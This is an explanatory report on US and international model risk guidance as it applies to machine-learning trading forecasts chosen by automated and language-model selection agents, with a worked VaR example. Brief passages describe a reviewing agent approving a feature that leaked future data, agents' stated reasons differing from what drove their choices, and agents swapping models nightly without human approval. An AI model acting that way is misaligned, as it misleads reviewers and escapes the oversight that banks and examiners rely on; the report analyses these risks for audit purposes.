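# Model risk management for machine-learning forecasts in finance, and the auditability of automated model selection

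## Forecasting models, model risk and automated selection

Model risk management is the set of practices banks and other financial firms use to control the harm that relying on quantitative models can cause. It covers how a firm builds a model, who checks it, who may change it and what records the firm keeps. A model here is a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. Both an option-pricing formula and a neural network that forecasts tomorrow's return on a stock are models.

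Model risk management practices were developed for models that people designed. Firms now also let programs choose the data features, the type of model and its settings. Some of these programs are agents built on a large language model (a neural network trained on text, like those behind chatbots). They write code, run it, read the results and choose what to try next. Anyone checking the resulting model has to reconstruct how it was selected, even though no person made all the choices.

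### What the forecasts do

Trading desks use forecasts to decide which positions to take. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026), a survey, divides quantitative trading into five stages: factor mining (the search for variables that help predict returns), signal discovery, portfolio construction, order execution and risk management. The early stages produce the forecasts, and all the later stages depend on them.

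The step from forecast to position can be mechanical. *AQuA* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts the return on each stock in a set of US stocks over the next thirty minutes. It buys the stocks whose forecasts are above an upper threshold and shorts those below a lower one, selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall in price. It then scales the day's positions according to a running estimate of volatility, the standard deviation of returns.

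A risk department uses volatility forecasts to estimate how much the firm could lose. The usual measure is value at risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. A 99% VaR of $2 million means that losses should exceed $2 million on about one day in a hundred. *Agentic Trading* (2026) lists VaR as an input to methods for sizing positions and as a quantity that firms monitor in real time while positions are open.

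### SR 11-7 and its vocabulary

Most of the terms that firms use for controlling these models come from SR 11-7, a supervisory letter issued on 4 April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Earlier guidance, such as an OCC bulletin of May 2000, had concentrated on validation, but the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) also covered the development, use and governance of models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) later issued substantially the same text for the banks it supervises, which gave all three federal bank supervisors one set of definitions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SR 11-7 as the US standard for more than a decade and applies the letter's terms even to trading agents that its drafters could not have had in mind.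 The agencies replaced the letter in April 2026, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps most of the terms.

Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused, and SR 11-7 treats error and misuse as its two main sources. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* explains that errors can enter at any point from design to implementation, whether in the theory, the sample, the input data or the code. Guo and colleagues describe an example from an early version of their system, in which one agent wrote data features as code and a second agent reviewed them. One feature was the volume traded since the market opened, divided by the volume for the whole day. Nobody knows the whole day's volume at noon, so the feature put future information into the forecast. The reviewing agent approved it, apparently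 because the description suggested that the feature used only past data. The feature scored far better than comparable ones, but the advantage vanished when the researchers split the data again, and a manual audit found the fault.

A sound model can still be misused. A bank may apply it to a new product or market that its developers never considered. Misuse can also occur without any action by the bank, when markets or customers change until the model is operating outside the conditions it was built for.

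Validation is the work of checking that a model performs as expected and of finding its limits. SR 11-7 gave it three parts:

- Evaluation of conceptual soundness asks whether the design, data and assumptions are justified for the model's purpose.
- Ongoing monitoring checks, once the model is in use, that it still works as intended and that its inputs and code are still correct. It includes benchmarking against other models.
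- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened.

Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis, but traders and bank supervisors use the term differently. Traders call any simulation of a strategy on past data a "backtest", even if they built the strategy on the same data. Bank supervisors mean a comparison of forecasts with outcomes over a period not used to develop the model. Under the FDIC's text, tests on holdout samples are part of model development and do not substitute for back-testing.

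Effective challenge is critical analysis by competent, objective people with the standing to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve made it a guiding principle of the whole letter and said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator who understands the model does not provide effective challenge if nobody has to answer their objections.

A model inventory is a firm's list of the models it uses, is developing for use or has recently retired, with their purposes, inputs, restrictions and validation dates. Documentation should let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it works, what it assumes and where it fails. Under the FDIC text, decision makers should also document the information that led them to select a model, which matters a good deal when a program does the selecting. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what was done, by whom or what, on which data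 and with whose approval. The FDIC wanted firms to log every change to model code and to prevent changes by anyone without approval.

Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can reconstruct and check a decision from its records. Ren and colleagues propose a simple test for agents. A reviewer should be able to recover one decision from the records alone, including its inputs, the context the agent retrieved, the tools it called, its output and any human intervention. None of the trading-agent studies they reviewed recorded everything needed to pass.

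### Three degrees of automated selection

SR 11-7 assumed that people choose models. Its text, as reproduced by the FDIC, attributes the selection of inputs and calculation methods to developers' experience and judgement as much as to their technical knowledge. In automated model selection, a program makes some of those choices. Each combination of features, model type and settings that the program tries is a candidate. A trial log is the record of every candidate, including the rejected ones.

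The simplest method is a grid search. A person picks the type of model, the features, the quantity to forecast, the data and the score, then lists a few values for each setting. Boosted trees, for example, add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A grid for them might hold five tree depths, five learning rates and eight numbers of trees. The program trains a model for each of the 5 × 5 × 8 = 200 combinations, scores each on data kept out of the training, and returns the best. In a random search, the person gives ranges instead of lists, and the program draws a set number of combinations from them. Neither search uses earlier results to choose what to try next, so anyone with the script and the random seed (the number that fixes the draws) can list all the candidates before the search runs.

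An AutoML system, short for automated machine learning, also chooses the type of model. Researchers call its task the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem, or CASH, where hyperparameters are settings that training itself does not fit. Suppose a person supplies algorithms $A^{(1)}, \dots, A^{(R)}$, each with its own space of possible settings $\Lambda^{(j)}$. The system looks for the pair that minimises the average loss:

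$$A^{*}, \lambda^{*} = \arg\min_{j,\ \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \ \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} L\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss of a model trained on $D_{\text{train}}$ and evaluated on the validation data $D_{\text{valid}}$, and $K$ is the number of train-validation splits. As *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026) explains, the search can also cover preprocessing steps. Each candidate is then a whole pipeline from raw columns to forecast, and feature selection becomes part of the search.

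AutoML systems search this space in different ways. H2O uses random search. TPOT and GAMA use genetic programming, which creates new pipelines by mutating and recombining good ones. Auto-sklearn uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and tries the candidate that looks most promising. Under genetic programming or Bayesian optimisation, each candidate depends on earlier scores, so nobody can list the candidates in advance, although a rerun with the same seed and software should usually reproduce them. A person still chooses which algorithms and preprocessing steps to include, as well as the target, the score, the data splits and the computing budget. With market data, that person must also put the validation days after the training days, because a random shuffle would let the model train on data from later than the days it is tested on.

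A selection agent proposes, runs and compares candidates and picks one, with a language model deciding what to try next. *AgentX* (2026), a report on a system for improving recommendation software, calls this level "experimental automation": the agent changes code, runs experiments, reads the metrics and logs, and chooses its next step from them. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) sets out one such loop in unusual detail, though for aerospace control and not for markets:

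1. The program shows the language model any warnings, the written research instructions, a summary of a parallel random search, the history of earlier runs and the current settings.
2. The language model replies in a fixed form. It gives a hypothesis, the settings to change, the mechanism it expects, a comparison with the best run so far and a numerical result that would count as failure.
3. A second program applies the changes and runs the experiment.
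4. The result joins the history, and the cycle repeats until a controlling program ends it.

The failure criterion in the second step must be recorded before the run, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

That agent changes only settings, whereas the agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) rewrote the model's code. People wrote the research brief and a workflow template, and stepped in a few times between phases. The agent picked the hypotheses, changed the code, interpreted the results and decided which changes to keep. People who use such an agent still set the goal, the data, the score and the budget, and still decide whether to use the winner. But the set of candidate models, which someone had to write out for a grid search or an AutoML system, may never be written down. Language-model agents do not reliably repeat their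 decisions on identical inputs, as Ren and colleagues point out, so an auditor cannot count on recreating that set by running the agent again, and the search is probably lost if the agent kept no trial log.

The boundary between AutoML and language-model search is blurry, and some systems combine the two. *Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (2026) describes a system in which a language model and a Bayesian optimiser both propose candidates within one search. For an auditor, the label matters less than whether anyone fixed the space of candidates beforehand and whether the program could write its own code.

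### Selection agents in financial forecasting

*R&D-Agent-Quant* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the better-documented examples of automated selection. Users supply background assumptions, a data interface, a required output format and an environment in which to run code. A language model then proposes a new factor or forecasting model, and a code-writing component implements the idea and repairs its own errors. The system backtests the result and keeps it if it beats the best so far. A statistical rule that learns from past improvements chooses whether to work on factors or models in the next round. The system stores each round's hypothesis, implementation and result.

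In one 12-hour run on 300 large Chinese stocks, using OpenAI's o3-mini (a weak model by the standards of late 2026), the system ran 44 loops, of which 24 were valid and 8 entered the set of best solutions. The final forecasts had an information coefficient, the correlation between forecasts and later returns, of 0.053 on test data from 2017 to 2020. The best conventional method in the comparison reached 0.042. Coefficients this small are normal in the field, and they make it easy for a candidate to look good by chance. Li and colleagues put the cost of using the system at under $10. At that price a team can easily run the whole search several times, and the log of the final run would then cover only a fraction of what the team tried.

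Guo and colleagues gave their agent much less freedom in response to the full-day volume error. The agent in the current version of AQuA cannot write feature or model code. It submits changes to a configuration file assembled from approved components, and each change defines exactly one candidate. People wrote the data splits, features, target and scoring program, and a person sets the research goal and supervises model promotion. The researchers trained on 2010–2019, left 2020 unused as a gap, and tested on 2021–2025. The selected model reached an information coefficient of 0.084, compared with 0.061 for the best standard model.

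AQuA's simulated trading strategy had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2.5 on the test years. This ratio is the average return above that on cash, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. It fell to about 2.0 when the researchers fixed every parameter using only earlier data, and the lower figure is a fairer guide to what a trader could have earned. The software returns only validation scores to the agent, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an operator with access to the data store could look at the test years. Because no technical barrier prevents this, they regard the isolation of those years as something to audit.

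At least one large asset manager uses such a system with client money. Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025) reported that the firm's quantitative equity unit, Man Numeric, had begun using a tool called AlphaGPT to generate, code and backtest trading ideas. In July 2026 Man Group's chief technology officer, Gary Collier, told Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast that "15 or 20 models" from its agent research system had passed a human investment committee and were fit to trade clients' assets (*One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*, an edited transcript by The Transcript Desk). In AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*, Ziang Fang, a portfolio manager at Man Numeric, said that AlphaGPT must state a hypothesis before any backtest and stick to it, and that it logs a reason for each choice. He said developers also inspect the code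 line by line before implementation. These details all come from the firm itself.

Under Fang's rule about hypotheses, neither a person nor the agent at Man Numeric may reverse a signal after seeing the results, because doing so risks data mining, which here means trying patterns until something fits. By contrast, the half of AQuA that searches for factors tests each signal in both directions and keeps whichever trades better. Guo and colleagues reason that a formula can hold real information even when the agent guessed its sign wrongly. That is true, but testing both directions also gives every idea two chances to look good, and a trial log that counts such a signal as one candidate undercounts the search. The reasons logged at Man Numeric are also limited as evidence. Ren and colleagues rank an agent's explanations as the weakest kind of evidence, because the stated reasons can differ from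 whatever produced the choice.

These systems forecast returns. *To Trade or Not to Trade* (2025) applied the approach to market risk, using language models to help build risk models that then informed trading decisions. It reports a considerable improvement over the weak baseline of buying and holding.

### A running example

A fictional equity desk illustrates the rules. It wants a model that forecasts next-day returns and volatility, and it gives a selection agent 1,000 trading days of data, about four years. Another 250 days, about one year, are holdout data, which are kept out of the search and used to test the chosen model. The agent tries 200 candidates and picks a boosted-tree model. The firm's model inventory will list only that model, while the other 199 candidates will appear only in the trial log.

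The winner has a Sharpe ratio of 1.6 over the 1,000 days, equivalent to, for example, an excess return of 16% a year with a volatility of 10%. With about 252 trading days in a year, the daily ratio is 1.6/√252, or about 0.1, so the average daily excess return is about a tenth of the daily volatility. This calculation does not establish whether a ratio of 1.6 is more than luck for the best of 200 attempts.

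The desk uses the forecast twice. It sizes positions with it, and it feeds the volatility forecast into the desk's 99% VaR. In the simplest case, the desk aims for a daily standard deviation of $T$ dollars and holds a position of $T/\hat\sigma$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the forecast volatility. If returns follow a normal distribution with a mean near zero, the reported VaR is

$$\text{VaR}_{99\%} = 2.33 \times \hat\sigma \times \frac{T}{\hat\sigma} = 2.33\,T$$

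The volatility forecast cancels out of the reported VaR. With $T$ at $1 million and a forecast of 1%, the desk holds $100 million of stock and reports a 99% VaR of $2.33 million. If true volatility is 1.25%, the actual 99% loss is about $2.9 million, and losses exceed the reported VaR on about 3% of days, or eight days a year instead of the two or three the desk expects. The reported VaR is still $2.33 million, because the error that understates the risk of each dollar also enlarges the position. The desk could detect the error only by comparing the reported VaR with actual losses.

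Using the same model for trading and VaR may also be misuse. If the agent ranked its candidates by Sharpe ratio, it chose the model for its trading performance. That ranking doesn't test whether the model gets the worst 1% of days right, which is the only thing the VaR figure is for.

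## Which US guidance covers the forecast and which covers the agent

The three US federal bank supervisors wrote their model risk guidance, SR 26-2, for banks, so whether it matters to the fictional desk depends first on who owns the desk. A hedge fund that owned the desk might use the guidance's vocabulary, but no bank examiner would review the model. The discussion below assumes that the owner is a US bank with $200 billion in total assets.

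The bank has to classify the boosted-tree model that forecasts returns and volatility, as well as the agent that selected it from 200 candidates. SR 26-2 covers the forecast fairly clearly. The agent is harder to classify because its status depends on a single footnote whose main terms the agencies left undefined.

### What counts as a model

The definition that the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies adopted in April 2026 is narrower than the one in SR 11-7.

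| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | A quantitative method, system or approach | A complex quantitative method, system or approach |
| What it applies | Statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions | Statistical, economic or financial theories |
| What it produces | Quantitative estimates from input data | The same |
| Inputs based on judgement | Included, if the output is quantitative | No mention |
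| Listed exclusions | None | Simple arithmetic; rule-based processes and software with no such theory behind them; generative and agentic AI |

The boosted-tree model meets the new definition. It is complex by any ordinary standard, and it uses statistical theory to turn market data into numerical forecasts. The agencies also wrote that their principles apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, and it is hard to see what that phrase would cover if it excluded models like this one. This weighs against the objection that boosting is more an algorithm than a theory, and that the agencies deleted the words ("mathematical" and "techniques") that would have covered it most easily.

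The word "complex" is harder to apply to the desk's value at risk. The reported figure is a single multiplication, 2.33 times the desk's target for its daily standard deviation, and SR 26-2 excludes simple arithmetic such as spreadsheet calculations. But the 2.33 comes from assuming that returns follow a normal distribution, which is statistical theory. The agencies did not define "complex", so a bank could argue either way. Under SR 11-7, a bank could not argue that the calculation was too simple to count, because the guidance also covered simple quantitative methods.

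The forecast, the sizing rule and the VaR formula are probably best treated as one model, which the words "system, or approach" allow. The desk's VaR hides errors in the volatility forecast only because of how those three parts combine. A bank that put only the forecast in its inventory and dismissed the rest as arithmetic would miss this interaction.

### Size and materiality

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank if the bank's models are widespread and complex enough to create significant model risk, or if the bank does things outside traditional community banking. A $12 billion bank that ran this equity desk would seem to meet at least the second condition. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that sent the new guidance to national banks, describes it as applicable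 to all community banks within those limits. The OCC had started to relax its approach in 2025, when it told community banks that its guidance did not require annual model validation.

Within a bank, the amount of work depends on the model's materiality, which SR 26-2 bases on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which the bank can measure by, for instance, the size of the portfolio that depends on the model. Purpose is qualitative, and the agencies generally regard a model as riskier if the bank uses it to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk. A high rating on either warrants fuller oversight. If the bank deems a model immaterial, it may only need to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

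At a volatility forecast of 1%, the desk holds $100 million of stock, or 0.05% of the bank's assets. If the desk used the forecast only for trading, the bank could plausibly call the model immaterial. But the desk also uses the forecast to calculate VaR, and because the purpose of VaR is to manage financial risk, this use makes the model more material, however small the portfolio. It is also a new use, since the agent selected the model for its trading performance. When a bank extends a model to a new use, the agencies say it is sound practice to consider further analysis of that use and to review the existing controls.

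Exposure also changes with the forecast. The desk holds a larger position when the forecast is lower, so a forecast of 0.5% would double the holding to $200 million. If the bank rates the model by the desk's average past position, it will understate how much could depend on the model in a calm market. The desk's position limit would be a safer measure.

How the agent found the model falls under a separate heading in SR 26-2, inherent risk, which covers a model's assumptions, complexity, input quality and data constraints. A search through 200 candidates on 1,000 days of data adds to inherent risk, although the agencies did not mention searches. The size of model risk depends on both inherent risk and materiality, but the bank rates materiality itself, and a low rating permits light treatment. A bank could therefore rate a trading model found through an extensive search as immaterial and never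 examine the search.

The agencies address this, if at all, by asking banks to assess risk in aggregate as well as model by model. Aggregate risk includes the risk from relying on common data, assumptions or methods. If ten desks each used the same agent on overlapping data, each model might be immaterial on its own, but all ten could share a mistake.

### Legal force

The agencies wrote that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Under footnote 1, however, they may still act on violations of law or on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". Unsafe or unsound practice is a standard in federal banking law that long predates any guidance on models.

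The difference affects what an examiner can write about the desk. If the bank kept no trial log of the 200 candidates, the examiner could not criticise it just because SR 26-2 calls for documentation of modelling choices. But if losses had also exceeded the 99% VaR on 3% of days for a year, and nobody at the bank had compared the two, the examiner could argue that the bank was running a trading book on a risk figure it had no reason to trust, and that this was unsound whatever the guidance recommends. The missing log might be part of the evidence. The agencies did not explain how far an examiner may rely on their description of sound practice when arguing that a bank's practice is unsound, and this seems likely to cause disputes.

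The threshold for bank examiners to issue criticism is politically contested. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported in October 2026 that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee had asked the regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. The senator was concerned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

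### Footnote 3

The agencies addressed AI in a footnote to the definition of a model. They excluded generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's own risk management and governance should still guide the controls it chooses for "any tools, processes, or systems not covered in this document". The guidance's principles apply to traditional statistical and quantitative models and to "non-generative, non-agentic AI models".

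The agencies defined neither "generative" nor "agentic". In common use, a generative model produces text, code, images or similar material, and an agentic system takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. The footnote places an AI model in scope only if it is neither generative nor agentic. A trading program that learned by trial and error to place its own orders might be agentic, and therefore out of scope, even if it contained no language model. The OCC's framework for examiners, published in November, includes a lexicon, but it cannot establish what the three agencies meant by these terms in April.

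A second gap matters more for automated model selection. The footnote classifies models by type, but the agencies wrote nothing about cases like the desk's, where a system of one type has designed a model of another.

### The desk's agent under the footnote

The bank could regard the agent as a development tool, like a statistics package. On this view, the boosted-tree model is in scope, and the bank has to justify the choices behind it regardless of who or what made them. The guidance's wording fits this view well, because a set of decision trees does not become generative when a language model chooses its depth. Under SR 26-2, a validator who checks conceptual soundness assesses and documents the model's design, including "key modeling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments, and data selection". These are properties of the boosted-tree model, so they are in scope too.

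In their guidance on vendor products, the agencies hold that the principles still apply when a vendor supplies data, parameter values or a complete model without disclosing the code or method. An agent that supplies parameter values without a reliable account of its reasons leaves the bank in much the same position, so it would be odd if the agent's opacity took the model out of scope.

The agencies wrote about development as something people do, and they describe the "developer's judgment" as an influence on a model's design, inputs, assumptions and method. When an agent has exercised most of that judgement, it is unclear who the developer is. The section on governance partly answers this, since sound practice includes identifying the individuals responsible for key activities from development onwards. The bank would therefore name a person who answers for the agent's choices. But SR 26-2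 does not settle whether the agent's stated reasons count as justification, or whether the 199 rejected candidates belong to the "developmental evidence" that a validator should evaluate.

The bank could also classify the agent as a separate system, outside the guidance and governed by the bank's own policies. This fits the wording too, and it is compatible with keeping the boosted-tree model and the choices embodied in it in scope. The agent's general reliability, its access rights and the contract with the language model's vendor are matters for the bank's own governance. The only mistake would be to conclude that the agent's choices are out of scope because the agent is, an inference that nothing in the footnote supports.

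The agent might well fall outside SR 26-2 even without the footnote. A model under SR 26-2 turns input data into quantitative estimates. The agent turns past results into a proposal for what to try next, usually code or a list of settings, and the estimates come from the candidates it runs. An AutoML system based on Bayesian optimisation is different because it estimates how well untried candidates will score. That sounds very much like a complex quantitative method that applies statistical theory, so the system's search component is arguably a model in its own right. Most people would not call that component generative or agentic.

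A bank that searches with a Bayesian optimiser may therefore have to treat the optimiser as a model, but if it gives the same job to a language-model agent, the guidance no longer covers the agent, even though the agent is harder to reproduce and can write its own code. The OCC has since given its examiners a framework they can use for such agents, published in November 2026 and covering "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) describes the framework as "more applicable" to generative and agentic systems than to other models.

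Instead of stopping after one search, the agent could keep running in production, searching again each night and replacing the model if it finds a better one. The bank could then argue that the deployed model is the entire pipeline, including the agent, and that the pipeline is an agentic AI model outside the guidance. This argument has some basis in the text, because the definition of a model covers a "system, or approach", and the pipeline as a whole turns market data into forecasts.

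There are several objections to this argument. On any given day, the forecast comes from a particular model that is neither generative nor agentic, and the footnote expressly applies the principles to such models. The agencies also anticipated that models would change, since they list the frequency and scope of changes among the factors that affect when and how a bank validates them. Accepting the argument would also create a bad incentive, because a bank could take a VaR model out of the guidance by connecting an agent to it and removing the human approval.

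The argument's strength depends on how often the model changes and who approves each change. If the agent proposes a replacement each quarter and a person accepts or rejects it, the bank has a series of ordinary models, each of which it can validate before use. If the agent replaces the model every night without anyone's approval, each version may be replaced before a validator could finish examining it. Only the selection procedure, which is agentic, lasts long enough to examine. The agencies did not address where one model ends and the next begins. On balance, the text supports keeping each night's model in scope, but a bank could take the opposite view without obvious bad faith.

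Some of the 200 candidates might include a feature that a language model computes by scoring the tone of the day's news. If one of these wins, the boosted trees are still in scope, but the generative model that produces one of their inputs is not. The agencies did not discuss such mixtures. The sensible course is to treat the score as an input whose quality adds to the forecast's inherent risk, and to test it as such. If the winner were a language model that wrote the forecast directly, the entire forecasting model would be out of scope. A bank that lets an agent choose among both kinds of candidate therefore also lets it determine whether the guidance applies, even though the desk's purpose, portfolio and VaR are the same in each case.

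In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a June 2026 opinion article in American Banker, Chris Stanley describes the same sort of mixture in lending. He writes that auditors already trace data from generative AI tools through banks' credit models and into the banks' reserves for expected loan losses. Auditors who do this have no reason to stop where SR 26-2's coverage ends.

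Because the guidance is not enforceable, moving a model in or out of scope changes less than it might appear to. Footnote 1 leaves the agencies free to act against unsound practice, and footnote 3 still directs the bank to its own governance. For an in-scope model, the guidance provides a shared account of sound practice that the bank can build on and an examiner will recognise. For an out-of-scope system, the bank has to write that account itself and persuade the examiner that it is adequate. For a large bank that already has a model risk department, claiming the exclusion for a VaR forecast would probably create more work than it saved.

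### The dispute over the exclusion

The agencies' only stated reason for the exclusion is that the technology is new and changing quickly. Supporters have argued for it in more detail. Stanley contends that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework to work, and that validation before deployment is "nearly impossible" when a model's behaviour and uses keep changing after release. He also thinks the old guidance guarded only against bad models, although a bank can also be harmed by failing to use good ones, for instance to defend itself against hackers. He says the footnote is "not a reprieve" and does not read it as permission to do nothing.

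In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked the federal government to clarify how existing model risk guidance applies to banks, non-banks and their service providers, as a way to encourage wider use of AI. SR 26-2 makes clear that it does not apply to generative systems, but it leaves open which standard does.

That is the critics' main complaint. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion article, accepts that rigid application of SR 11-7 to language models was slowing careful deployment and that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit, but objects that they put nothing in its place. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. Agents often work in networks where one agent's output is another's input, and the article argues that errors can then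 spread with nobody clearly accountable. It cites a Deloitte report in which close to three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. Those figures cover companies in general, so they are weak evidence about banks, which have had to govern models for years. The full-day volume error that AQuA's reviewing agent missed is a closer example for forecasting.

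Stanley's point about validation is strong for a selection agent that keeps changing after deployment, such as the one that reselects every night. It is much weaker for an agent that runs once and produces a fixed boosted-tree model, because the bank can test that model for as long as it likes before using it. The critics' claim that nothing replaced SR 11-7 is also weaker for this second agent, since the principles still cover the model it produces. Nothing has replaced guidance on the search itself, including how much freedom the agent should have and what it should record.

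The change also left banks and examiners with less detailed guidance on models that remain in scope. The OCC rescinded the 2011 guidance along with the "Model Risk Management" booklet of its examiners' handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. SR 26-2 is shorter and more general than what it replaced, and it gives validators of machine-learning models only one brief paragraph on documentation.

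A post on the community blog of FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, advised practitioners to stop citing SR 11-7 as the reason that a generative system needs validation. According to the post, the system still needs validation, but US banks should now base the requirement on consumer-protection law, third-party risk and their boards' existing commitments on model governance. Consumer-protection law does little for the desk, because forecasts of stock returns involve no consumer. The bank would be relying on its duty to manage risk from the language model's vendor and on its own policies, which it can rewrite. The general requirement of safety and soundness would support both.

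Others think examiners have enough to work with. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, published in September 2026, Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued that examiners can use existing tools to check that these systems operate safely, even though the federal guidance stopped short of rules (Harker, 2026). State attorneys general want more. According to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), the federal agencies spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance, and the attorneys general asked Congress to go in the opposite direction.

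Regulators have begun to ask banks about AI during routine examinations without waiting for the dispute to end, according to a Reuters report relayed in June 2026 by PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that their umbrella group had published questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use. A bank that relied on footnote 3 to avoid preparing answers would be taking a considerable risk.

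### The promised request for information

The agencies presented the exclusion as provisional. In its bulletin of 17 April 2026, the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The FINOS post connects this plan with a speech that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, gave in Singapore in November 2025. Barr wanted decisions by generative AI to be "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable", and according to the post, he thought that current systems struggled with all four. If a selection agent chooses differently when rerun on the same data, its decisions are not replicable.

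The three bank regulators do not seem to have issued their planned joint request about AI agents. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a note from the consultancy Charles River Associates, still described it as planned on 9 July 2026, and news coverage through late November showed no sign of its release. This is not proof, since an official notice can go unreported, but a joint request on this subject would normally attract attention.

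Two other federal requests for comment are easy to confuse with the promised one. In March 2021, five years before the exclusion, the same three agencies, together with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the regulator of credit unions, issued the *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It covered governance, risk management and controls, including for machine learning. The White House science office made the other request in September 2025, about regulations that hinder AI in general, and the Consumer Bankers Association was responding to that one. Neither covered how SR 26-2 should treat an agent that builds a conventional model. Even if the promised request does, it will only collect comments, and the agencies would still have to draft any guidance.

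## What supervisors in Britain, Canada, the euro area and Singapore ask

The US agencies have not yet issued their request for comment on agentic AI, but supervisors elsewhere have already published expectations that apply to the desk's agent, the model it chose, or both. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is Singapore's central bank and financial regulator.

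The PRA, OSFI and the ECB wrote about choosing between candidate models, setting hyperparameters and controlling models that change by themselves, so much of their guidance applies to the desk, even though they did not have a selection agent in mind. MAS wrote about AI of every kind.

### Who has to comply

In Britain, the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) took effect on 17 May 2024. The principles apply to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their regulatory capital with their own models. If a firm has permission for even one kind of risk, the principles cover every model that informs its business decisions, "regardless of technology", in the PRA's words. They do not cover insurers, credit unions or the UK branches of foreign banks. The original text was still current in January 2026.

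SS1/23 sets expectations rather than rules, but each firm should give a named senior manager overall responsibility for model risk management and record that duty in the manager's statement of responsibilities. Firms also assess themselves against the principles at least once a year, and the PRA can ask to see the results. If a London desk kept no record of its model search, a supervisor could ask the manager why the self-assessment had missed it. A US examiner would need to find a more serious problem before criticising the firm, because SR 26-2 rules out criticism for non-compliance alone.

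OSFI's *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers more firms than SS1/23. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including the Canadian branches of foreign banks, whether or not they use their own models to calculate capital. If the fictional US bank ran its desk from a Toronto branch, it would have to follow E-23, while the same desk in a London branch would fall outside SS1/23. OSFI also sets out expectations, which each institution applies in proportion to its size, complexity and risk.

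The ECB's guidance covers fewer models but rests on law. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank needs the ECB's permission to calculate capital for credit, counterparty or market risk with its own model. In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) explains how it decides whether a bank meets the Regulation's conditions. The guide adds no legal duties, and where the ECB calls something best practice, a bank may comply in another way. But a bank that fails to convince the ECB cannot use the model for capital. The current version, from June 2026, lists no changes to the section on machine learning, which dates from July 2025.

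The ECB expects banks to manage the risk of all their models, but its detailed guidance is for models that determine capital. A forecast that the desk used only for trading would fall outside the guide, and so would a VaR that the bank used only for internal limits.

The EU's AI Act lists assessments of individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but not trading or market-risk forecasts. The ECB thinks the Act could affect capital models through the creditworthiness listing. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for the listed uses apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so banks will need to check which date is in force.

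MAS's guidelines have the widest scope. MAS issued the final version on 7 October 2026, and according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), it applies to all financial institutions and all AI technologies. The law firm Hogan Lovells listed banks, insurers, payment firms and capital markets intermediaries as covered by the proposal. Bank examiners in the United States would not examine a hedge fund that owned the desk, but a fund manager licensed in Singapore would probably have to follow the guidelines.

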